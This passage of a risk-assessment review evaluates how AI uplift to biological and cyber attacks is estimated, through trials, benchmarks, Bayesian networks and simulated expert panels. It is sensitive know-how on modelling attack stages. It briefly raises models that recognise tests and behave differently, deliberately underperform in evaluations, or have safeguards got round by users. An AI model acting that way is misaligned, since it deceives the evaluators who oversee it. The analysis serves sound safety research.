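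Splitting improved accuracy for five of the six large quantities. Direct estimates of car accidents were wrong by a factor of 93 on average, and split estimates by a factor of 1.9. The paper describes the typical gain for large quantities as twentyfold, but that figure comes from subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold. Splitting reduced accuracy for three of the four modest quantities. For the yearly number of Argentine immigrants, the average error grew from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47.

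MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that people have little feel for very large numbers. An earlier paper by Armstrong mistakenly reported that a Philadelphia radio station received 66.5 billion cards in a contest, instead of 66.5 million, and later papers repeated the figure without question. MacGregor and Armstrong expected very small numbers to cause similar trouble, but didn't test any in their experiment. People may also misjudge a yearly chance of a fraction of a percent, which would favour splitting the forecast into factors.

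Splitting also requires parts that are easier to estimate than the whole. In the immigration problem they weren't, since people disagreed about each part as much as about the answer. Righetti's attempt rate has the same weakness. His interval for the rate among biologists spans two orders of magnitude, slightly more than his interval for the annual chance of an epidemic. The number of science graduates is much easier to estimate, but an accurate count can't make up for a poor attempt rate.

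Correlated errors are another danger, and *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to them. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives the random error of a decomposed probability from the properties of its parts. In a simple version of that calculation, if a direct forecast is typically wrong by a factor of ten, the product of six parts with independent errors does better only if each part is typically wrong by less than a factor of about 2.6. If all the errors go in the same direction, the limit is about 1.5.

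Splitting a forecast into factors may not reduce experts' overconfidence either. *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* reports two experiments in which programming students estimated how long their projects would take. Almost half of the actual times fell below the 1st percentile or above the 99th percentile of the students' distributions, where about 2 percent should have fallen. Estimating each subtask separately didn't help. If biosecurity experts are similarly overconfident, the intervals in Righetti's model are too narrow.

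None of these experiments tested a chain of conditional probabilities like the stages of an attack. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* makes the same criticism of the wider literature, much of which concerns sales forecasts and other time series. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found surprisingly little research comparing decomposed forecasts with direct ones. They also warned that splitting a forecast can reduce accuracy when the parts are unfamiliar or when people tire from answering so many questions. Righetti's reviewers had up to 36 percentiles to estimate in each scenario, and one said, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

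The essay proposes a small trial in which four forecasters would make about 70 predictions, spending 20 minutes on each and splitting a random selection of them into factors. The fixed time matters because splitting a question makes people think about it for longer, which could by itself improve their answers. The trial would need questions that resolve soon, such as those about elections or product launches, and a method that works for these might still fail for an event that has never happened.

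## From uplift trials to stage probabilities

Researchers can't run an experiment on a whole biological attack, but they can test people on single stages. In an uplift trial, they give some participants an AI system, restrict the others to the internet, and compare the results. Righetti's main scenario starts from a hypothetical uplift trial in which AI raises graduates' success rate in the laboratory by 10 percentage points. Several real trials have reported results, and the largest laboratory trial found no such gain, though it tested AI models from the summer of 2025.

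An analyst can't copy a trial result directly into a decomposition model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that researchers disagree about what uplift means. RAND has counted any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute asks how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in the real world. Improvement is easier to measure in volunteers, but the analyst has to estimate it for bad actors.

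### Converting a result into a factor

The analyst has to decide which stage the trial tested. If participants only wrote plans, the result is evidence of how well they can plan, but little evidence of whether they could do the laboratory work.

The analyst also has to choose whether to express the gain as a ratio or in percentage points. Suppose AI raises success in a trial from 5 to 15 percent, which is a threefold rise or a gain of 10 points. Righetti's baseline for science graduates is 1 percent, so applying the ratio gives 3 percent, while adding the points gives 11 percent. The last column uses the same inputs as the earlier tables of his model, except for the graduates' laboratory success.

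| How the gain carries over | Graduates' laboratory success with AI | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 0.16% |
| As a ratio of 3 | 3% | 0.22% |
| As 10 percentage points | 11% | 0.47% |

Whether to carry over the trial's ratio or its percentage-point increase depends on why the attackers' baseline is lower than the trial's. Attackers may face extra barriers that AI doesn't affect, such as having to equip a laboratory. If one in five gets past those barriers, success rises from 1 to 3 percent, and the ratio is the same as in the trial. But if AI gives a tenth of people a way to succeed that doesn't depend on their ability or circumstances, the percentage-point increase is the same. Righetti used percentage points, which gives a higher estimate of risk when the baseline is low.

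The participants in a trial are also not attackers. One simple way to allow for this is to add a transfer factor, t:

ratio for attackers = 1 + t × (ratio in the trial − 1)

If t is 1, attackers gain as much as the participants did. If t is 0.5, a threefold gain in the trial becomes a twofold gain for attackers. No trial measures t, so it needs a separate range of values.

Finally, the model has to include the trial's interval as well as its best estimate. The interval adds fairly little to the uncertainty in the total risk. The earlier calculation for biologists gave a result spanning 3.2 orders of magnitude, and multiplying it by a ratio with a tenfold interval would widen that only to about 3.4. The interval matters much more for estimating how much AI multiplies the risk from a group of attackers, because the factors that AI leaves unchanged cancel out of that multiplier.

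### Trials of planning and knowledge

The early trials tested written plans. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a trial that assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts rated how viable the plans were, and the ratings didn't differ significantly between the two conditions. RAND summarised the result as no measurable change in the risk of an attack.

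*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the p-value as 0.64. This means that if the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64 percent of the time. The models may still have made a substantial difference, because 15 teams are too few to rule one out. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither this trial nor another early one was conclusive. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

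Anthropic's later planning trials gave higher ratios. Gupta and colleagues list 2.53 for participants using Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for those using Claude Sonnet 4, both models from 2025. Zhang, Knight and colleagues note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that the Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to that model. But a plan that scores 2.5 times as high isn't necessarily 2.5 times as likely to work, because one serious mistake can ruin an otherwise correct plan.

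Zhang and colleagues ran a larger trial, in which 57 novices did computer-based biology tasks. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one task under one condition. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

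The AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so more practice with AI might raise the novices' scores even if the models stayed the same. The trial is good evidence that AI helps novices answer difficult biology questions, but putting 4.16 into the laboratory factor would be a mistake because nobody in the trial did laboratory work.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a much smaller trial, in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. Ten used a version of Beam, the company's new AI model, and ten used Kimi K3, a competing model. Beam users scored 0.4 on average and Kimi users 6.6, but the median in both groups was zero. One Kimi user scored 56 and accounted for about 85 percent of that group's points.

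Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because no group worked without AI. It can only compare Beam with Kimi K3, and ten people per group are too few to do that well. Two of the ten Kimi users scored above zero, which is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. The company treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several, and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

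### Trials in a laboratory

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, a common, harmless three-day task. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, and the other five could use only the internet. Three of the five with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

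The pilot is tiny, but its results for each day are conditional on the day before, which is what a model builder would want from a trial.

| | Day 1 | Day 2, if day 1 succeeded | Day 3, if day 2 succeeded | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 60% |
| Internet only | 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 20% |

The success rate for the whole task was three times as high with AI, but a rough 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 20. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so neither row shows what people could do without that help.

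The gap narrowed when participants could try again. After two attempts, four of the five AI users had finished. The paper reports three of five for the comparison group, although its account of who passed on the second attempt implies a total of two. AI's advantage therefore fell from threefold to either twofold or 1.3-fold. A ratio from a single attempt may overstate the benefit to an attacker who can keep trying.

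Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future trials let participants attempt every segment of a task, even if they failed the previous one. This would provide more data on later stages, but a decomposition model would still need the success rate among people who had passed the earlier segments.

They also doubt that significance tests make sense for such trials and would put more effort into observing how AI helps. Observation can show which stage AI affects, but a decomposition model also needs an estimate of how large the effect is.

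The trial whose results Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict was large enough to give a more useful number. The non-profit Active Site ran it in the summer of 2025. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, reports that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists at troubleshooting, but that it was unclear whether a novice could turn that knowledge into practical work.

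*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks, which used harmless materials and together resembled making a virus. One group had only the internet, while the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, paid for part of the trial, and Righetti was one of the paper's two senior authors.

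Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The trial was much less sensitive than its designers had intended, because they had expected 19 percent of the internet group to succeed and far fewer did. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling, which would have meant about 17 percent succeeding with AI. The trial could therefore easily have missed a moderate benefit, but would probably have detected a gain as large as Righetti's 10 percentage points.

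Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the result as some assurance against a large effect, together with signs of modest help. On the cell culture task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier. The team also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. More people in the AI group than in the internet group completed the step in 21 of the 22 cases.

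Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools information across tasks. It gives a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a typical single task (0.74 to 2.62). The team chose this model after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Applying 1.42 to each of three stages would give 2.9 for the sequence, more than twice the model's estimate of 1.32. The two figures probably differ because AI didn't help equally with every task and the same able people tended to pass several of them.

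### Why didn't AI help more?

One explanation for the result is that novices lack practical skill, which a chatbot can't give them. Another is that the chatbots gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) tested the second explanation by reviewing the conversations and laboratory notebooks from one of the core tasks. The task began with a choice participants could make entirely at a computer.

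Of the 60 AI users who got that far, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly. Only 12 then succeeded in the laboratory, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several options, and the notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked.

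Both versions give the same overall success rate, 12 out of 60, but they imply very different stage probabilities.

| | Original count | Revised count |
|---|---|---|
| Made a workable choice | 56 of 60 (93%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |
| Then succeeded in the laboratory | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |
| Expected successes if AI always gave the right choice | 13 of 60 | 25 of 60 |

Perfect advice would hardly have helped on the original count, but it would have doubled the number of successes on the revised count. The figure of 25 is probably too high, since people who made the wrong choice may also have been worse at the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how those people would have done if they had chosen correctly.

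They also report that AI models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This is a strong reason not to treat the trial as a measurement of current AI, which reflects more than a year of further progress. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected little change. After seeing the trial's result, they gave a median forecast that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030. They made those forecasts before the new analysis of the notebooks.

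The trials compare as follows. The interval for the Los Alamos pilot is a rough calculation from its counts.

| Trial | AI tested | Participants | Task | Ratio, AI to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Summer 2023 | 15 teams | Written plan | No significant difference | |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | o1 (2024) | 10 | Laboratory | 3 | 0.5–20 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mid-2025 | 57 | Computer-based | 4.16 | 2.63–6.87 |
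| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | 153 | Laboratory | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Reflection AI | Beam and Kimi K3 (2026) | 20 | Written plan | No internet-only group | |

Zhang's and Hong's teams tested AI from roughly the same months, and their intervals nearly overlap. The participants and study designs also differed, but the difference in tasks is the most likely reason for the gap. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work.

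### The laboratory result in Righetti's model

Active Site's trial is the closest so far to the one in Righetti's scenario. The table uses the trial's results for the science graduates' laboratory factor, with everything else at the baseline. The row in percentage points uses a difference of −1.4 points, with a 95% interval of about −10 to +7, from a standard calculation on the trial's counts.

| Result inserted | Graduates' laboratory success | Annual chance of an epidemic |
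|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1% | 0.16% |
| Observed ratio, 0.79 | 0.8% (0.2–2.6%) | 0.16% (0.14–0.21%) |
| Ratio from the pooled model, 1.32 | 1.3% (0.7–2.4%) | 0.17% (0.15–0.20%) |
| Difference in percentage points, −1.4 | 0% (0–8%) | 0.13% (0.13–0.38%) |
| Righetti's 10-point gain | 11% | 0.47% |

The top of the interval raises the annual chance by only about a third when applied as a ratio, but more than doubles it when applied in percentage points. Applying the best estimate in percentage points would give a success rate below zero, so the table shows zero. Neither method reaches the 10-point gain, so the trial is evidence that AI in mid-2025 fell short of Righetti's scenario for people like these participants.

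The ranges in the last column reflect only the trial's sampling error. They leave out uncertainty about the attempt rate, the other factors, and whether the trial's result applies to attackers.

It would be wrong to replace Righetti's 1 percent baseline with the 6.6 percent that the internet group achieved, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials. They also did the three tasks separately, without having to join them into one process. Using 6.6 percent anyway would raise the annual chance from 0.16 to 0.34 percent before AI had any effect, so the choice of baseline can matter more than the measured uplift.

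The trial also provides no evidence about biologists with doctorates, who account for three-quarters of the baseline risk in the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more experience gained more, but hardly any participants had much experience. If AI doubled biologists' laboratory success and did nothing for anyone else, the annual chance would rise to 0.28 percent, which is higher than the model gives using the upper end of the interval for the ratio observed in novices.

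### Scoring the steps that an AI system writes

Trials are slow and expensive, so some researchers have looked for an automatic substitute. Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, have a language model write instructions for an attack, estimate the chance that each step is right, and multiply:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

MOCET score = chance of success × casualties per past attack

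cumulative score = MOCET score × number of attackers per year

To estimate each p, a program converts the step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the 20 most similar items in a collection with known results, and uses their success rate. Kim and Potluri checked this method on academic test questions, where it gave higher estimates for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

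They applied it to a modified version of Llama 3 8B, a small model that was already old in 2025. For one biological agent, the estimated chance of success was 1.18 percent. Past attacks with that agent had caused about 50 casualties each, counting injuries as well as deaths. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.58 casualties per attempt. With 30 attempts a year, the cumulative score is 17.5.

The figure of 30 is the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017, so using it assumes that every mass murderer switches to this weapon. Righetti's tables imply fewer than three attempts a year worldwide.

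The stage probabilities are also questionable. A laboratory step's resemblance to a correctly answered test question is weak evidence that the step will work, let alone that a novice could carry it out. Two annotators with doctorates put the chance of success for the same biological instructions at 16.5 percent, 14 times the program's estimate. For a chemical agent, they put it at 0.5 percent, compared with the program's 0.82 percent. The annotators considered the biological instructions 33 times as likely to work as the chemical ones, while the program's two estimates were close.

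Kim and Potluri argue that an error of about 10 percent in the step probabilities changes the result by only about 1 percent. But their derivation assumes that the analyst knows the average step probability, and that some steps are easier than average and others harder. If an attack has ten steps and the estimate for each is 10 percent too low, the product is 65 percent too low.

They recommend treating MOCET scores as order-of-magnitude estimates, and say the method is more reliable for comparing safety measures. It might be useful for checking whether a new filter makes a model's instructions worse. But the scores don't measure uplift, because they don't subtract what an attacker could achieve without AI.

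### The threshold-exceedance framework

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tried to standardise the human trials instead. Their framework requires researchers to decide in advance who counts as a non-expert, which attacks are in scope, and how large a gain is "material". For biology, a participant must have taken at least one relevant university-level course but must not have finished a degree in the subject. The scenarios must involve attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties.

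Participants in the framework's own trial wrote attack plans over one or two days. One group planned without AI on the first day and revised its plans with AI on the second. Another planned without AI and stopped after one day, and the third used AI from the start. In the framework, "generative" uplift is the difference between first-day plans written with and without AI, and "revisionist" uplift is the difference between the first group's plans before and after it received AI.

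The revisionist figure combines the effect of AI with that of additional time. People may improve a plan just by spending another day on it, and no group spent that extra day without AI. Adding a group that revised its plans using only the internet would separate the two effects.

Experts who didn't know which group had written a plan scored each of its stages for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. They also estimated the chance that the whole plan would succeed. This could be very useful for decomposition models, because an analyst could multiply an expert's stage probabilities and compare the product with that expert's overall estimate. The scores are still opinions about written plans that nobody tried to carry out.

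Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. For biological weapons, they sometimes rated AI-assisted plans as equal to expert instruction but did not confirm a material gain over public tools. This kind of verdict can help a company decide whether to release an AI model, but it is less useful as an input to a decomposition model, because missing the threshold doesn't mean the gain is zero. The analyst needs the estimated gain and its interval for each stage, whether or not the gain meets the threshold.

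### From volunteers to attackers

For safety, trials must use harmless substitute tasks, which may be easier or harder than the real work. Most forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed thought that success in Active Site's tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to make an influenza virus. That supports using such tasks to compare people, but it doesn't show that AI would help as much with making the virus as with the tasks. An AI system also has less reason to refuse a harmless task, so an attacker asking about a dangerous virus might get less help than a trial participant did.

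An analyst should separately estimate the share of attackers who get past a model's safeguards. Active Site removed the filters, so its result applies most directly to attackers who can get round them or who use an unprotected model. If AI without filters added 10 points and the filters stopped four attackers in five, the average gain across all attackers would be 2 points. But in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Companies have changed their safeguards since then, so that figure may no longer apply.

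An AI system may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Reflection AI checked how often Beam said it was being tested, and in most of its safety tests the rate was similar to that in ordinary conversations. This is mildly reassuring, but the company acknowledges that a model could recognise a test without saying so. In a human trial, such a model might give more or less help than it would give an attacker, and the participants might never notice.

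Differences in time and motivation can bias the result in either direction. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing the study, and 84 percent met its attendance requirement over eight weeks. On Righetti's curve, only half of the attackers who have worked for a month are still trying after two months. The trial may therefore overstate how many people would persist. But participants couldn't study the tasks outside their sessions, while a committed attacker could work all day for a year. If AI mainly speeds up the work, its effect on success would depend heavily on when people give up.

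People's beliefs about AI could also change the attempt rate. During Active Site's trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Righetti assumed that non-specialists would try twice as often because success had become more likely, but a mistaken belief that AI helps could lead them to try more often even if it didn't raise their chance of success.

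## Bayesian networks that link benchmark scores to attack success

Uplift trials are slow, and newer AI systems soon overtake the ones tested. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring, are practical to run on every new system, but their scores are not probabilities of events in an attack. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI tried to connect the two by asking experts to estimate each factor in a decomposition model, supposing AI could solve tasks of a given difficulty, and putting the answers into a Bayesian network. Their published test case is AI-assisted cyberattack, where there are far more incidents to learn from than in biology.

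### The six steps

1. Define scenarios. The analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. Their example categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, of which they modelled nine.
2. Build the model. Each scenario has a number of actors, a number of attempts per actor per year, a chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Quantify the baseline. The analysts estimate every factor for attackers who get little or no help from AI, using past incidents, and an outside expert reviews the values.
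4. Choose indicators. An indicator is a measurement of what an AI system can do. SaferAI has used benchmarks so far, though trial results or incident reports could serve too.
5. Estimate uplift. Experts estimate each factor again for hypothetical AI systems at about five levels of the indicator.
6. Aggregate. The analysts fit a distribution to each estimate and use Monte Carlo simulation to obtain a distribution of yearly harm.

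Much of this is established practice in industries such as nuclear power, but linking each factor to a benchmark is unusual. Experts assume that an AI system can solve a particular benchmark task, and any easier one, more than nine times out of ten, and that it mostly fails at harder ones. They then estimate a factor, such as the chance that a criminal group using that system would complete one step of an attack.

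### The network for ransomware

SaferAI's fullest example, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, models a moderately skilled criminal group that extorts money from small businesses. This is the only scenario for which human experts estimated the effect of AI. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The model has ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so an expert who answered every question gave 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with a range and a rationale for every estimate. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

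The network has a node for each of two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench is based on 40 real software flaws. Each node holds the hardest task the AI system can solve, and arrows run from it to the factors it informs. Setting the two nodes gives a distribution for every factor, and the model multiplies the factors to get expected harm per year.

The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue. If a step succeeds only when two methods both work, the model multiplies their probabilities. If either method is enough, the result depends on whether the attacker can try both. When two independent methods each work 30 percent of the time, the step has a 51 percent chance of success if the attacker can try both and a 30 percent chance if the attacker must choose one.

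In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was lower for espionage by states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Language models had supplied the estimates for both, and their written explanations included the possibility that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. The estimates also fell because the language models often gave narrower and more symmetrical intervals than the baseline had. For a log-normal factor, narrowing the interval from two orders of magnitude to one cuts the mean by about half, even if the median stays the same. A risk model can therefore show AI reducing the risk because the estimator was more confident.

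SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions, and the figures are more than a year old. Once AI can solve every benchmark task, the benchmark node is at its maximum, so the network can't reflect further improvement in AI.

### A three-node example

A small network with invented probabilities shows how the method works. It has one node for the benchmark and one for each of two stages of an attack. Arrows run from the benchmark to both stages and from the first stage to the second.

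| Hardest task the AI can solve | Chance of passing stage 1 | Chance of passing stage 2 after stage 1 | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Medium | 40% | 35% | 14% |
| Hard | 60% | 50% | 30% |

Changing the benchmark node from "easy" to "hard" raises the probability that an attempt succeeds from 6% to 30%. With 100 attempts a year and $1 million of damage per success, expected annual harm rises from $6 million to $30 million. If the benchmark node also affects the number of attempts, and attempts double, expected annual harm reaches $60 million.

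The bottleneck also shifts from stage 1 to stage 2 as the AI goes from solving only easy tasks to solving hard ones. SaferAI found a similar shift in its ransomware model. Without AI, attackers were more likely to fail at gaining higher-level permissions than at moving between computers on the victim's network. With the AI of late 2025, they were more likely to fail at moving between computers.

So far, simply multiplying the stage probabilities would give the same answers as the network. The network becomes useful when the analyst doesn't know which AI the attacker has. Suppose the chances are 50 percent easy, 30 percent medium and 20 percent hard. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.2 percent. Averaging each stage separately and multiplying the averages gives 12.1 percent, which is too low because AI that helps with one stage also tends to help with the other.

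An analyst can also work backwards from evidence. If an attack succeeds, the chance that the attacker had the most capable AI rises from 20 percent to 45 percent (0.2 × 30 / 13.2). If the same attacker tries again with the same AI, the chance of success is about 19 percent instead of 13. But there are hardly any biological attacks to update on. An analyst could enter the result of a laboratory trial instead, but only if the network included a node for it.

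### Turning a benchmark result into a probability

The results of such a network depend on experts' estimates of how an AI's benchmark performance affects an attacker's chance of success. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tested this approach on a single step, a criminal group's development of malicious software. They told the experts that the group had a 25 percent chance of success without AI. The experts then saw five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty, measured by how long the fastest human team had taken. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI could solve.

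The team invited 20 experts from government, universities, think tanks and research laboratories to a two-hour online workshop, and nine attended. Two left halfway through, and the team later excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. The table gives averages of the remaining experts' final estimates, calculated from the published answers.

| Fastest human time on the hardest task solved | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
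|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

For the hardest task, group A's average estimate implies that AI would make success at this step nearly three times as likely as in the baseline, and group B's implies about one and a half times as likely. The combined figure of 58 percent lies between the two groups' estimates, and no expert gave an estimate near it. By that point, only three experts remained in group A and two in group B, so the average also depends on who happened to stay.

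The groups disagreed about what the benchmark measures. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited skills and would benefit greatly from AI that could solve the benchmark's puzzles. Group B thought that real attacks involve many connected problems, unlike the isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Measuring the AI system's score better would not have settled this. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzle benchmarks would not help, and recommended tests closer to the real task, such as uplift trials.

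The workshop had other weaknesses. The experts had only 15 minutes per task, and some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the tasks kept getting harder. Discussion did clear up some confusion. One expert lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75 to 30 percent after hearing from the others.

The contrast between o3's virology score and the results of Active Site's laboratory trial suggests a similar gap between score and risk for biological benchmarks. Williams and colleagues collected forecasts that link a benchmark directly to the total risk, so the forecasts don't show which step the experts thought AI would help with.

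### Language models as simulated experts

Human panels were expensive, so SaferAI used them for only one of its nine cyberattack scenarios and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimate the effect of AI in the other eight. The team gave the model five professional profiles, such as threat analyst and malware specialist, and asked it to analyse each benchmark task before estimating.

For the ransomware scenario, the team could compare the simulated experts with the human panel. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the panel's on average and never more than 15 percent away. But their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70 percent lower. These errors compound when the model multiplies the three estimates, so if each were half the panel's, expected harm would be an eighth as large. The panel's estimate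 of how much AI multiplies the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less uplift from AI that could solve a harder task than from AI that could solve only an easier one. The estimate for the more capable AI should be at least as high, since it can do everything the other can. This may mean that the ranking of tasks by difficulty was wrong, but the human experts weren't perfectly consistent either. One apparently didn't notice that their figure was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same estimate at every level of capability.

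Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested the idea more thoroughly. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyberattack study. They first checked whether simulated panels could predict an AI system's known benchmark score from the scores of other systems. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98. The predictions became nearly worthless when the names of the systems and benchmarks were hidden, so the panels were using what they knew about the systems. This is good evidence that language models can estimate benchmark scores, but it does little to show that they can estimate how often criminals succeed.

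The researchers then repeated both of SaferAI's human studies with simulated panels. In the malware exercise, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5 percentage points on average and Claude Opus 4.1's by 13, while the two human groups differed by 17. The simulated panels therefore agreed with group A at least as well as group B did. But if group B was right, both simulated panels overestimated the effect of AI.

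In the ransomware exercise, Lorenz and Fritz again found close agreement on probabilities but less agreement on counts. At high levels of AI capability, Claude Opus 4.1's estimates of uplift were higher than the human experts' estimates, whereas those of SaferAI's simulated experts had been lower. The direction of the error seems to depend on which language model an analyst uses.

One disagreement came from the wording of a question. The briefing said that 30 percent of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay lose $550,000. The question was about the amount lost by those who pay, but most of the simulated experts started from the average over all victims, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 percent of the human median. Rerunning a human panel to fix one ambiguous question would have been much harder.

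The simulated panels were less reliable at estimating their own uncertainty. Their stated ranges contained the true benchmark score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Using different profiles also added little variety. After a round of discussion, estimates from different profiles on the same language model differed by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while estimates from the same profile on two different models differed by 4.4 points. Running five profiles on one model is therefore more like asking one expert five times than consulting a panel. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round of answers and from disagreement between models.

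Neither study included biological questions, but the results are discouraging for biology. Simulated experts did worst at estimating counts, and the weakest input in Righetti's model is a count, the number of people who would attempt an attack. A language model can't make up for missing data, though it could help an analyst find badly worded questions before paying a human panel.

### What SaferAI's network leaves out

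SaferAI's Bayesian network includes few of the kinds of dependence that such a network can represent. Its benchmark nodes account for AI that helps with several steps at once, but it has no node for differences in skill among attackers of the same type and no link between the number of attackers and their chance of success.

SaferAI asks for the chance of passing each step given success at the previous one, but not for the chance after a failure. In the three-node example, this would mean leaving out the chance of passing stage 2 after failing stage 1. An analyst can calculate how often attacks succeed without that number, but can't use evidence that an attacker has passed stage 2 to work out how likely it is that they passed stage 1. The team therefore describes the network as "somewhat underparameterized".

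The model also keeps defences fixed while AI improves, and assumes that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities. SaferAI left out developers' safeguards because attackers could still get round them, but it suggests multiplying by the chance that they do. That factor could matter a great deal in a biological model.

Each factor depends on a single benchmark, even when that benchmark is a poor fit. For example, SaferAI had no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so the experts had to infer that ability from hacking tasks. In the online discussion of the models, a critic doubted that benchmark scores were much use for judging the likely impact of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Krys agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and said the team was adding more realistic tests and evidence from incidents.

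An error in the benchmark score would affect every factor at once. Suppose evaluators in the three-node example rate an AI system as medium when it can solve hard tasks, perhaps because they tested it badly or it deliberately underperformed. The network then underestimates the chance of success at both stages and gives an overall chance of 14 percent instead of 30. Murray and colleagues expect the possibility of such an error to matter more than any other parameter once a network represents it explicitly.

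SaferAI has not yet checked its models against real incidents. It proposes to test them by predicting the results of uplift trials and looking for changes in the number of cyberattacks. Biologists could also predict trial results, but biological attacks are too rare for the second test.

### Networks for chemical and biological attacks

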